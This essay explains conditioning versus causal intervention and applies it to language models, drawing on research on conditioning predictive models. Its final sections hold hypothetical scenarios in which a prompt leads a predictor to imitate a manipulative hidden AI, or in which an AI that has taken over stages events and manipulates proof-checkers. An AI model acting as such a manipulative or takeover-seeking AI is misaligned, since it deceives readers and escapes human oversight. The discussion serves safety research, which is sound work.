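# Prompts as Evidence: Why Conditioning a Predictor Is Not Intervening on the World

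## What is the difference between observing a fact and bringing it about?

An observed fact is evidence about both its causes and its consequences. If someone brings the fact about from outside, it still has its consequences, but it is not evidence about its usual causes, because they did not produce it this time. Statisticians call the first kind of reasoning conditioning and the second intervention. The two often give different numbers for what sounds like the same question.

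The difference matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their basic training makes them predictors, models that give the probability of the next piece of data, such as a word, from what came before. A user who types "suppose the price were twice as high" mostly wants to know what doubling the price would do. For a predictor, the sentence is one more observation, and shops that charge twice as much tend to differ from other shops in more than price. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the same question as an example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Sales data alone cannot settle what doubling a price would do, because earlier price rises happened under market conditions that may not hold now.

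### Conditional probability and causal graphs

Conditioning has an exact definition. The conditional probability of A given B, for which the notation is P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Conditioning A on B means discarding every case in which B is false and counting how often A is true in the rest. Suppose it rains on 30 days in a hundred, and a path is muddy on 24 of those days and on 8 of the 70 dry days. Then P(mud | rain) is 24/30, or 0.8. Similarly, P(rain | mud) is 24/32, or 0.75, so a walker who finds mud should raise the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.75. If the walker instead makes the path muddy by emptying a bucket of water over it, the mud is no evidence of rain, and the probability stays at 0.30.

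The ratio doesn't show which way causation runs, so probabilities alone can't separate the walker from the person with the bucket. The usual tool for this is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter control the flame, and the flame controls how well the meat cooks. If the gas is connected and the igniter pressed, a cook who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is at low and that the meat will come out rare. If somebody instead forces the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match, the meat will still come out rare, but the knob may be at high.

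*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines the operation do(X = x) as replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other function in the model unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into X and keeps those that lead out of it. P(Y | do(X = x)) is then the probability of Y in the altered model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the notation is a little misleading, because do(X = x) is a change to the model, not an event to which the original model assigns a probability.

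Observing a variable and intervening on it most often give different results because of a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes one informative about the other beyond any effect the first has on the second. The encyclopedia's example is a woman named Cheryl who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days but can't tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. Yet the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If she overrides her habits and decides for herself whether to eat one, the probability is 0.26 either way, which is her overall migraine rate.

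### A worked example: prices in two kinds of store

Many cases in practice combine a confounder with a real effect, and the observed figures can then suggest an effect in the wrong direction. In an example with invented numbers, two kinds of store sell the same product.

| Kind of store | Share of stores | Chance of a high price | Chance of a purchase at the high price | Chance of a purchase at the low price |
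|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upmarket | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Discount | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The graph has three arrows. The kind of store affects both the price and whether a shopper buys (customers at some stores have more money), and the price also affects whether a shopper buys. In both rows, the high price makes shoppers less likely to buy.

Now an observer learns only that a shopper faces a high price. The first step is to work out what kind of store this probably is:

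P(upmarket | high) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The second step averages the purchase probabilities with these updated weights:

P(buy | high) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

For a low price the weights swap over, since only one low-priced store in five is upmarket:

P(buy | low) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

So shoppers who face the high price buy slightly more often. A manager who thought the price caused this would raise the price.

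An intervention gives another result. Suppose a regulator imposes the high price on every store. This erases the arrow from the kind of store to the price, so the price is no longer a clue to the kind of store, and the weights stay at one half each:

P(buy | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

P(buy | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

Imposing the high price instead of the low one lowers the purchase probability by 20 percentage points, whereas the observed probability is 4 points higher at the high price. The 24-point gap between these two results comes entirely from what the price indicates about the store. Seeing a high price shifts the weights towards upmarket stores, which raises the purchase probability by 15 points (from 0.35 when the price is imposed to 0.50 when it is observed), while seeing a low price shifts them towards discount stores and lowers it by 9 (from 0.55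 to 0.46). The observed difference is positive because the inference about the store here outweighs the deterrent effect of the price.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives an example in which smokers get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, but more within both the countryside and the city. This happens because most of the smokers live in the countryside, away from city pollution that is even worse for the lungs than smoking. The store version also matters in practice, because researchers have measured demand curves for simulated shoppers, which are language models acting as customers.

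### The adjustment formula, and when the two answers agree

With Z for the confounder, the two calculations look like this in general, where Σ means a sum over the possible values z of Z:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The second line is the adjustment formula. It differs from the first only in the last factor, where it uses the original distribution of the confounder instead of the updated one.

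The formula depends on having the right graph, which the data may not reveal, so the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about the causes. Imagine another town where price affects the kind of store, because a shop that charges a lot attracts wealthy customers and becomes upmarket. Every probability could be the same as before, but there would be no common cause to adjust for. Imposing the high price would give a purchase probability of 0.50, because it would change the kind of store too. Pearl notes that when arrows join every pair of the three variables, as in the first town's graph, the graph can't be tested with data on those variables.

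Conditioning and intervening agree in some situations, such as when the person making the prediction already knows every common cause of X and Y. In an upmarket store, the probability of a purchase at the high price is 0.6 whether the store chose the price or a regulator imposed it, because the type of store is already known and the price gives no further information about it. The precise condition is the back-door criterion. The known variables must include no consequence of X, and they must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

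The other situation is when a randomiser set X, such as a coin flip, whose outcome does not depend on anything that came before. If one owner controlled all the stores and flipped a coin for each price, half of the high-priced stores would be upmarket, and the ordinary conditional probability P(buy | high) would be 0.35 without any adjustment. Medical trials assign treatments at random for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that random assignment removes the usual causes of treatment, so both groups should have the same mix of background conditions as the population.

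Cheryl can get the same benefit if she knows she is overriding her usual habits. She should then remove the arrow from potassium to bananas in her causal model of herself, and plain conditioning will also give her 0.26.

### Risk calculators in medicine

Doctors face this problem when they use models that estimate a patient's risk. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, discuss a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model gives a risk of 11%. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", it gives 8%. The difference is probably due to confounding, with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both leading doctors to prescribe the drug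 and raising the risk. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that stopping the medication would reduce her risk.

Policy-makers have made a similar mistake in practice. A model of covid-19 deaths, built on the records of over 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, predicted a lower risk for smokers than for comparable non-smokers. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first took this to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. The problem was probably that the model held respiratory disease fixed, not that it lacked a confounder. Respiratory disease is a consequence of smoking, and the back-door criterion rules out holding fixed the consequences of the factor being studied.

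The size of the error in such readings varies. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, refitted the New Zealand model and predicted the effect of changing a patient's condition in two ways, by editing the relevant entry and by using methods designed to estimate causal effects. For people with high cholesterol, editing the entry lowered the median risk from 3.1% to 2.2%, while a causal estimate lowered it only to 2.8%. But the causal methods gave different results. For blood pressure, they lowered the median risk from 4.9% to between 3.2% and 4.5%, depending on the method.

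This does not make them bad models. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful. They argue that these models aim to predict an outcome, not to estimate the effect of changing a risk factor. According to *From algorithms to action*, an outcome model estimates the chance of the outcome assuming that doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before.

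### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns what an action would lead to, such as whether aspirin will cure this headache. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the three levels as seeing, doing and imagining. In general, information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one.

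The third level is easy to confuse with the second, but the store example can separate them. A shopper met a high price and left without buying, and we want to know whether she would have bought at the low price. The procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to condition on everything observed, replace the equation for the price, and recompute. The first step gives a probability of 0.64 that she was in an upmarket store. The high price alone would make it 0.8, but discount shoppers are more likely to leave without buying. The remaining steps depend on how the same shopper would respond to both prices, which the table doesn't give. If everyone who buys at the high price would also buy at the low one, the probability that she would have bought is 0.28. The intervention figure for a low price was 0.55, but that was for shoppers in general, with nothing yet observed about them.

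### What a language model learns to predict

A language model first trains on text alone. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which penalises the model heavily when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, as *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on the use of these models in physics, explains.

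The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose a phrase continues with "expensive" 70% of the time in the training text and with something else 30% of the time. If the model gives "expensive" the probability p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Izzo (2026) states the general result in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. A model that could represent any function would minimize its average penalty by giving each token a probability equal to the number of times the token follows the context, divided by the number of times the context occurs. This is the definition of conditional probability again, with counts in place of probabilities.

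Real models only approximate this ideal. Izzo compared the Pythia models, an older family with up to 12 billion parameters, with the counts in their training data, using a sample that balanced short and long contexts and rare and common ones. The match was almost perfect for 20% of the sample and varied widely for the rest, though it generally improved with larger models and more training. Long contexts rarely repeat in any collection of text, so a useful model has to generalise from similar contexts, and counts cannot describe everything it does. Developers also train their chatbots further. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, the stage described here, from post-training, which modifies a next-token predictor for useful tasks.

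Still, pre-training trains a model to match a conditional distribution, and most text about prices comes from a world in which stores set prices for their own reasons. In the town with the invented numbers, a predictor that fitted the local writing perfectly would give a shopper who faces a high price a 0.5 probability of buying. It would give 0.35 only where the preceding text made it clear that something like a coin flip had set the price.

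## What does a prompt tell a predictor?

In the store example, the only hidden fact was the kind of store. Real text has a longer history. Something happened or somebody made it up, a person wrote about it for some reason, the page reached the internet, and a developer's software collected it. A prompt gives a predictor evidence about all of this. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) built an account of language models on this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They wanted to know how people could safely use very capable predictors without being able to read what the predictors have worked out internally.

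### Training data as the output of a camera

The account uses a thought experiment from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. A predictor forecasts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Suppose a thief is going to steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera to hide the theft. The predictor will forecast the same picture as if the diamond were going to stay, because it is trained only to predict the picture.

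A language model's "camera" is the process that turns the world into training data. Events lead people to write things, some of the writing ends up on the internet, and software scrapes the pages, filters them and splits them into tokens. To predict the resulting text, a model needs some representation of the world that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a large model simulates only one author at a time, since what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the author's immediate environment in some detail and remote parts of the world in less detail. The model even has to estimate when a text was written, because training doesn't present documents in chronological order.

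A prompt then conditions the model on the camera having produced certain tokens. The model infers the hidden states most likely to have produced those tokens, a step Hubinger and colleagues call back inference, and predicts the next tokens from there. Hidden states are facts about the world that influenced the text, whether or not the text mentions them.

Back inference can reach into the past. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably already there yesterday. The find did not put it there, but a predictor that conditions on the find has to revise its picture of yesterday all the same. (Had a prankster buried a chest tonight in order to stage the find, it would tell us nothing about yesterday.)

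The model's inferences also depend on the information it already has. The paper's other example is the observation that Evan Hubinger, its first author, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with detailed information about him might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

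Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a serious earthquake has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a family reason for leaving has a probability of 1 in 25, and either would make him move half the time. If these are the only possible reasons, the probability of the family reason given the move is

(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.98

A model with information about where he grew up might give the family reason a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The same calculation then gives the earthquake a probability of about 0.91. Earthquakes are no more common than before, but the ordinary explanation is now much less likely. So a better-informed predictor can assign a higher probability to a dramatic event, given the same sentence.

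### Observation conditionals

Someone who asks about the diamond wants to condition on the fact that the diamond is in the vault, but they can only condition on what the camera shows. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and every prompt is one. Putting "New York Times" above an article conditions on text containing those words, which could also be a parody. Developers could allow more precise conditions by attaching web addresses and dates to the training documents, but these are also observations, and someone could have faked them.

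The difference shows up in two samples they took from a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. They first gave it only a heading for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, which was a sensible prediction because a document with that heading was very unlikely to contain one. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, the model introduced a report that presented a full solution. But the new heading only made the document more likely to *claim* a solution. They note that they couldn't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at finding one.

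Dates in a prompt raise the same difficulty. Another GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Someone who writes "2050" above an article may therefore get present-day fiction about 2050 rather than a forecast. This evidence is weak because the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100, and it accepted an article about midterm elections when the date was a year that had none.

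### When the best explanation is that somebody wrote a prompt

A model can also infer that the text is a prompt. Suppose the chance that a certain news report is genuine is one in a billion, and the chance that somebody would type the same words as a prompt is one in a million. Then the text is a thousand times more likely to be a prompt than a report. A model can assign probability to this explanation because its training data probably contains examples of prompts and their answers. It may also assign probability to other explanations, such as that a malicious author or the model itself wrote the text. If the model infers that the text is a prompt, it may predict what the user would have typed next, such as further instructions, and never produce an answer.

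Hubinger and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. One is to keep the model from recognising prompts, for instance by using a second model to discard any that look artificial. They doubt this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but a person inventing a text from the future can't supply the right pair.

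The other way is to let the model recognise the prompt and hope that training has taught it the right general rule for what to do next. They want the model to predict what its cameras would most likely show if the condition held, rather than how the prompt itself would continue. Both rules could fit the same training data, so the outcome depends on which one training tends to favour. They are quite uncertain which that is, but find the desired rule "at least quite plausible". They also expect developers to work on the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only lengthens its users' questions is of little use. Even the desired rule can go wrong if the training data contains prompts, because the most likely place for a strange text may then be a database of prompts.

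The desired rule also has a drawback. Suppose a prompt describes a shopper who faces a high price. A model that attributed the text entirely to the user's invention would have no reason to infer an upmarket store, because the user, not the store, chose the price. But under the unwanted rule, that model would only predict the user's next sentence. Under the desired rule, the model gives a useful answer by treating the high price as something that turned up in the data, so it again has reason to infer an upmarket store.

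### The claim that prompting is a do-query

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, seem to say the opposite of all this. They write that prompting corresponds to an interventional query, one with a do in it. Their subject is whether text from language models has the same statistical structure as human text, and they suggest a reason why it might not. People usually start with a context, some idea of what they want to talk about. The context influences how a text begins, which they call the prefix, and the context and the prefix together influence how it goes on, the suffix. The context is therefore a confounder of the prefix and the suffix. With c for a context and Σ for a sum over all contexts, they give these two formulas:

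P(suffix | do(prefix)) = Σ P(c) × P(suffix | prefix, c)

P(suffix | prefix) = Σ P(c | prefix) × P(suffix | prefix, c)

The first is the adjustment formula again, with the context in place of the kind of store.

In their example, people only ever talk about the weather or tell fairy tales, and 75% of conversations are about the weather. Every conversation opens with one of three sentences, all equally common. "It is a sunny day" opens a conversation about the weather 50% of the time, "It is a lovely sunny day" 85% of the time and "It is raining" 90% of the time, which averages out at 75%. Now a user prompts a model with "It is a sunny day". If the model treats the sentence as an observation, it should continue with the weather half the time:

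0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

Suppose instead that something forced every conversation to open with this sentence. People would still want to talk about the weather three times out of four, so the answer would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The two accounts are compatible, because "do" here describes the user's action. The user supplies the prefix, which did not come from a conversation about the weather or a fairy tale. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner also say that a language model learns the second formula. So although the user intervenes on the input, the model's prediction is the same as if that input had been observed, which gives 0.50.

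Their experiments don't show how much this mismatch affects real text. If it were the main reason model text differs from human text, adding context to the prompt should steadily reduce the difference, because the two formulas agree once the context is known. The researchers tried prompts ranging from a few keywords to long excerpts of the original article. One of their measures was self-similarity, which concerns whether a text has the same statistical pattern at small and large scales. On that measure, a summary gave less natural text than unordered keywords, which contain less information. The argument from the formulas holds if their causal graph is right, but the experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

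### The text generator and the world in the text

The text generator and the world its text describes are two causal systems that are easy to confuse. The generator is a program that takes in a prompt and puts out tokens, while the described world contains things like stores and earthquakes. Changing a prompt intervenes on the generator, but not on anything in the described world.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats the generator as a causal model. At each step the model supplies next-token probabilities, and a sampler uses random noise to pick a token. The prompt and the noise are independent, and nothing else enters from outside, so the generator has no confounder. P(output | prompt) therefore equals P(output | do(prompt)), as in the case where a coin flip set the price. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in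 causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) treats prompts the same way. In its example, a prompt that asks for a politically progressive tone makes progressive text far more likely than it is across all prompts. Compared only with prompts that ask for political text, it also makes conservative text less likely. Both are real effects of the prompt, but only on the program's output.

The generator can even produce events in the reverse of their order in the world. Chatzi and colleagues had two small, openly available models make up census records that listed each person's details in a fixed order, ending with occupation, income and then education. If someone edited the income upwards, a model that had learned that high earners tend to have degrees would be more likely to write in a degree. The edit would affect the education the model writes next, but in the world a person's income is only evidence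 about their past schooling, and a pay rise does not change it.

The researchers edited sex and race. With Llama 3 8B-Instruct, changing a man to a woman left the income the same or lowered it in most cases, and the reverse change left it the same or raised it, although the median incomes of the generated men and women were identical. These results show what the model associates with sex rather than how sex affects pay, and the researchers warn that such results may not match people's own causal understanding of the world.

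Pearl's third level, the question of what would have happened in one particular case, also applies to the generator. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this question from an intervention. Rerunning an edited prompt is an intervention because the sampler draws new noise, whereas a counterfactual has to reuse the original noise. In Chatzi and colleagues' version, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, and a later run can reuse the same random numbers. They tried this on a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With new noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the old noise, it followed the original up to the island, but Maeve then wished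 for her lost love and got him back. Since everything else was the same, the new name alone caused the happy ending.

However, keeping the noise fixed doesn't keep a character's disposition fixed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which a model sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the animal had been a lion and option 2 had meant facing it, a counterfactual about tokens would still make "2" more likely because the model picked it before, so a player that was cautious with the bear would become reckless with the lion.

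It can also be hard to tell which part of an edit had the effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. Even an edit that is exact in tokens changes several things at once in meaning and style. The same comparison did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the method can detect real effects. Showing that a model has drawn an inference from a changed detail requires a paraphrase baseline of this kind.

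### Do models really reason like this?

Hubinger and colleagues agree with one objection to their account, that language models are not Bayesian reasoners with a neat list of hidden states. When a reader of the online version asked how literally to take the idea, one of them replied that they did not expect a model to contain a Bayesian network or carry out literal back inference, and that both were "conceptual handles" for thinking about how a predictor might work.

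Some small networks come close to the literal version. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports exact Bayesian inference in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The tasks were artificial, with probabilities that can be calculated exactly, such as tracking a hidden state that changes over time, and the result does not extend to Bayesian reasoning in general. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) is closer to the store example because its tokens are effects of a shared hidden cause. Across 45 trained networks, the tokens moved the internal activity along a common direction, and the position along it indicated which value of the hidden cause the evidence favoured.

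Results for full-sized language models are more mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families after pre-training only and found that the larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate the theorem when they revise their beliefs in response to evidence in a prompt, though they could already make complex updates with suitable tools. These findings are compatible, since consistency can improve with size and still be poor.

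Poor updating doesn't turn conditioning into intervention. In the store example, seeing a high price should raise the probability of an upmarket store from 0.5 to 0.8. A model that only got halfway, to 0.65, would put the chance of a purchase at

0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.425

This is halfway between the conditional answer of 0.50 and the interventional answer of 0.35. So a model that updates too little can land nearer the interventional answer by accident, without representing the price as imposed. A model that updated too much would miss in the other direction. The objection does rule out using the theory to predict exact numbers. The theory predicts which way a model's answers should shift when a prompt changes, and only experiments can show by how much.

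### Assistants trained on human feedback

The other objection is that a model may no longer be a predictor after post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the hypothesis that the model is still a predictor and that RLHF has only added a condition, roughly that the text is of a kind people rate highly. They call this "plausible, but uncertain".

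There is a mathematical argument in its favour. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model's probabilities. If training maximises the average reward minus a standard penalty of this kind (the KL divergence, with weight β), the best possible result is

P_tuned(output | prompt) = P_pre(output | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward in the role of the evidence. If raters like two continuations equally, their relative probabilities stay as pre-training left them. The predictor from the store example would keep its 0.50 unless raters preferred the interventional answer.

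Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers can make the penalty weak or leave it out. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. Predicting helpful people requires some machinery for pursuing goals, and training might keep that machinery and discard the rest of the predictor. Or the condition might be so complicated that a simple goal-seeking system would take less information to encode. They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the result of training depends heavily on where it starts, since it starts from a predictor, and they suggest mixing some pre-training back in to keep the model predictive.

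Further training changes the statistics of a model's text. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner compared pre-trained models with versions tuned to follow instructions, and had both continue a short opening without instructions. The larger pre-trained models, sampled at their original probabilities, wrote text that was on average about as hard to predict as human text, while the tuned models wrote more predictable text. An assistant's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to frequencies in its training data. This difference in predictability does not decide between the two views, because a predictor conditioned on text that raters like would also write more predictably.

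Tuned models still fill in other details based on the one a user changes. Both models in the census experiment had been tuned to follow instructions. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the recorded race of Asian American people to Black, one of the models, Ministral-8B-Instruct, moved their occupations away from science and engineering and towards the humanities.

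## Why does a counterfactual prompt lead to conclusions nobody asked for?

In the census experiment, editing a person's race also changed their occupation. A counterfactual prompt, which describes a situation the user knows or believes to be unreal, can change much more. The prompt states a fact that is unlikely given everything else in the training data. The predictor assigns probabilities to the histories that could have led to that fact, and the most likely one usually differs from the actual world in other ways too. The predictor then continues the text as if those differences were also real.

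Hubinger and colleagues use an exceptionally strong game of chess to illustrate how a predictor weighs explanations for a text. Such a game was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. A user who pastes in the game and asks for an interview with the winner may want a grandmaster's thoughts on the endgame, but a predictor with recent data has good reason to write about a program.

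How far a prompt can shift the predictor's beliefs depends on how unlikely the stated fact is. Bayes' rule says that

P(history | fact) = P(history) × P(fact | history) / P(fact)

Since P(fact | history) can't be more than 1, conditioning on a fact can multiply the probability of a history by at most 1 / P(fact). In the store example, the high price had a probability of 0.5, so it could at most double the probability of either kind of store. It raised the probability of an upmarket store from 0.5 to 0.8. A fact with a probability of one in a thousand can make a history up to a thousand times more likely.

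### A document that claims to solve alignment

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a prompt may lead a model to predict what a manipulative AI would write. Suppose a user wants good safety research and gives the model the beginning of a document, dated next year and presented as a solution to the alignment problem. People might have written it, but they are unlikely to solve the problem so soon. A manipulative AI might also have written it to influence its readers, including people who only see it as a predictor's output.

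Let the prior probability that such an AI exists unnoticed be 0.001, and suppose that it would be certain to produce the document. In a world without the AI, the document appears with probability 0.0001. (All three numbers are invented.) Then

P(AI | document) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The model's continuation will therefore mostly be its best prediction of what a manipulative AI would write. The model only has to represent the possibility that such an AI exists, even if it isn't superhuman itself and its training data contains no text by one. Hubinger and colleagues think that even a rough prediction of such an AI's output could be dangerous.

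If something outside the model's world places the document there instead, it is no evidence about the AI:

P(AI | do(document)) = P(AI) = 0.001

A forecast of what happens after the document appears would then give the AI no more weight than before.

Lucassen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, write the conditional calculation in terms of odds. If a condition has probability x without the AI and probability 1 with it, the condition multiplies the odds of the AI by 1/x, which here is 10,000. This gives a rough limit on what a user can safely ask for. With a prior of 0.001, a condition with a probability of 0.1 without the AI raises the AI's probability to only about 1%, while a condition with a probability of 0.001 raises it to 50%. The calculation uses the model's probabilities, which can differ from the user's. A user might think a certain war quite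 likely, but a model that predicts international politics better might assign it a probability near zero.

### What if the AI would not have written this document?

The result depends on the assumption that the AI would produce exactly this document. Lucassen and colleagues assume that the AI can work out what users will ask for and arrange the world to match. In a comment on their essay, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, questioned this. If the AI has to guess, and guesses right with probability p, the odds are multiplied by p/x instead, which can be less than 1. With the same invented numbers as before:

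| Probability that the AI would produce this document | Probability of the AI, given the document |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

At 0.0001, the document is equally likely with and without the AI, so it is not evidence either way. At lower values, it is evidence against the AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the assumption of perfect foresight is "clearly not fully true" and say that a lower probability would let users ask for less likely things before reaching the danger point.

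Jermyn suggested that users could exploit this by choosing at random between ten equally useful conditions, since the AI could then match the chosen one at most a tenth of the time. Lucassen replied with an example of four events that can't happen together, each with a probability of 1/8 in a world without the AI. If the user picks one at random, the AI has a 1/4 chance of having brought about the right one, so conditioning on it doubles the odds that the AI exists. But the user could simply have conditioned on one of the four happening, without specifying which. That has a probability of 1/2 without the AI, so even an AI that was sure to bring it about would only double the odds. The random choice therefore added nothing to the benefit of asking for something less specific. Jermyn agreed, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea.

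The other likelihood, 0.0001, may be too low, because the prompt conditions only on a claim. A reader of Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that a company's announcement that it has solved alignment also fits a world in which the company is mistaken. If mistakes and jokes made such documents appear 1% of the time, the AI's probability would be 0.09, not 0.91. A user who tries to rule out human error by adding details that a mistaken document wouldn't have, such as proofs that several researchers and proof-checking programs have approved, can make the hidden AI a better explanation. Those details also make the whole prompt less likely in a world without the AI, and as Jermyn says, an AI that had taken over could have manipulated the checkers.

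Hubinger and colleagues mention a more harmless explanation that the model might infer, which is that alignment research is further along. Suppose the model gives such a world a probability of 0.01, and the document a probability of 0.1 in that world. This history then explains the document as well as the AI does (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), and the AI's probability falls from 0.91 to about 0.48. Hubinger and colleagues say that this could limit how strange the model's predictions become. It would help less if the model knew the state of the field well, because the model would then have little reason to believe that the research was so advanced. It also wouldn't suit every user. Someone who asks how today's governments would react to a solution would get the reaction of governments that had taken the problem seriously for years.

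People also disagree about how likely the manipulative AI is to begin with. Jermyn had proposed a prompt in which humanity bans research on machine learning in the year 2000 and publishes a solution to alignment in the year 4000. A commenter thought it more likely that an AI had taken over and was staging these events so that it would be simulated. The commenter argued that, in general, if a future gets very little of its probability from the present as we know it, more has to come from other pasts. Jermyn asked why the staging should be more likely than people having behaved oddly. That is a fair question, and we can't answer it from the calculation because the 0.001 was made up.

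### A nuclear war in 2020

Some counterfactual prompts contradict the training data. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a nuclear war because it would set AI development back while some safety researchers survived and kept working. A user could also set the war in the past, when a powerful AI was less likely to exist. But if the prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020 and the model's training data run to 2022, the data include two years of text from a world where no such war happened.

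According to the paper, it is unclear what a model would infer from this prompt. It might infer that the user wants a counterfactual past, as intended, and would then write a history of the survivors' research. It might infer that the text is fiction, which seems quite plausible given how many stories people have written about nuclear wars, and would then write a plot. Or it might infer that deceptive superintelligences have manipulated the past, in which case the records can't be trusted and the model may write whatever the manipulators want people to read.

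These readings all explain how the text could exist when the records show no war. An intervention needs no such explanation. Treating the prompt as an intervention would make this a question at Pearl's third level. The predictor would keep what its data imply about the world up to the war, impose the war, and recompute everything after it. The newspapers of 2021 and 2022 partly result from there having been no war, so the predictor would rewrite them, and they wouldn't contradict the prompt. It also wouldn't have to find a cause for the war, so relations between the nuclear powers in 2019 would stay as they were.

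Ruling out fiction and forgeries does not turn conditioning into intervention. Lucassen and colleagues ask how useful an "omniscient narrator" would be, meaning some way of giving a model facts about the world directly instead of through documents. If this narrator reported the war, the model could rule out a novel or a forged archive. But the model would still be conditioning on the report, so it would still infer that something had gone badly wrong between the nuclear powers before 2020.

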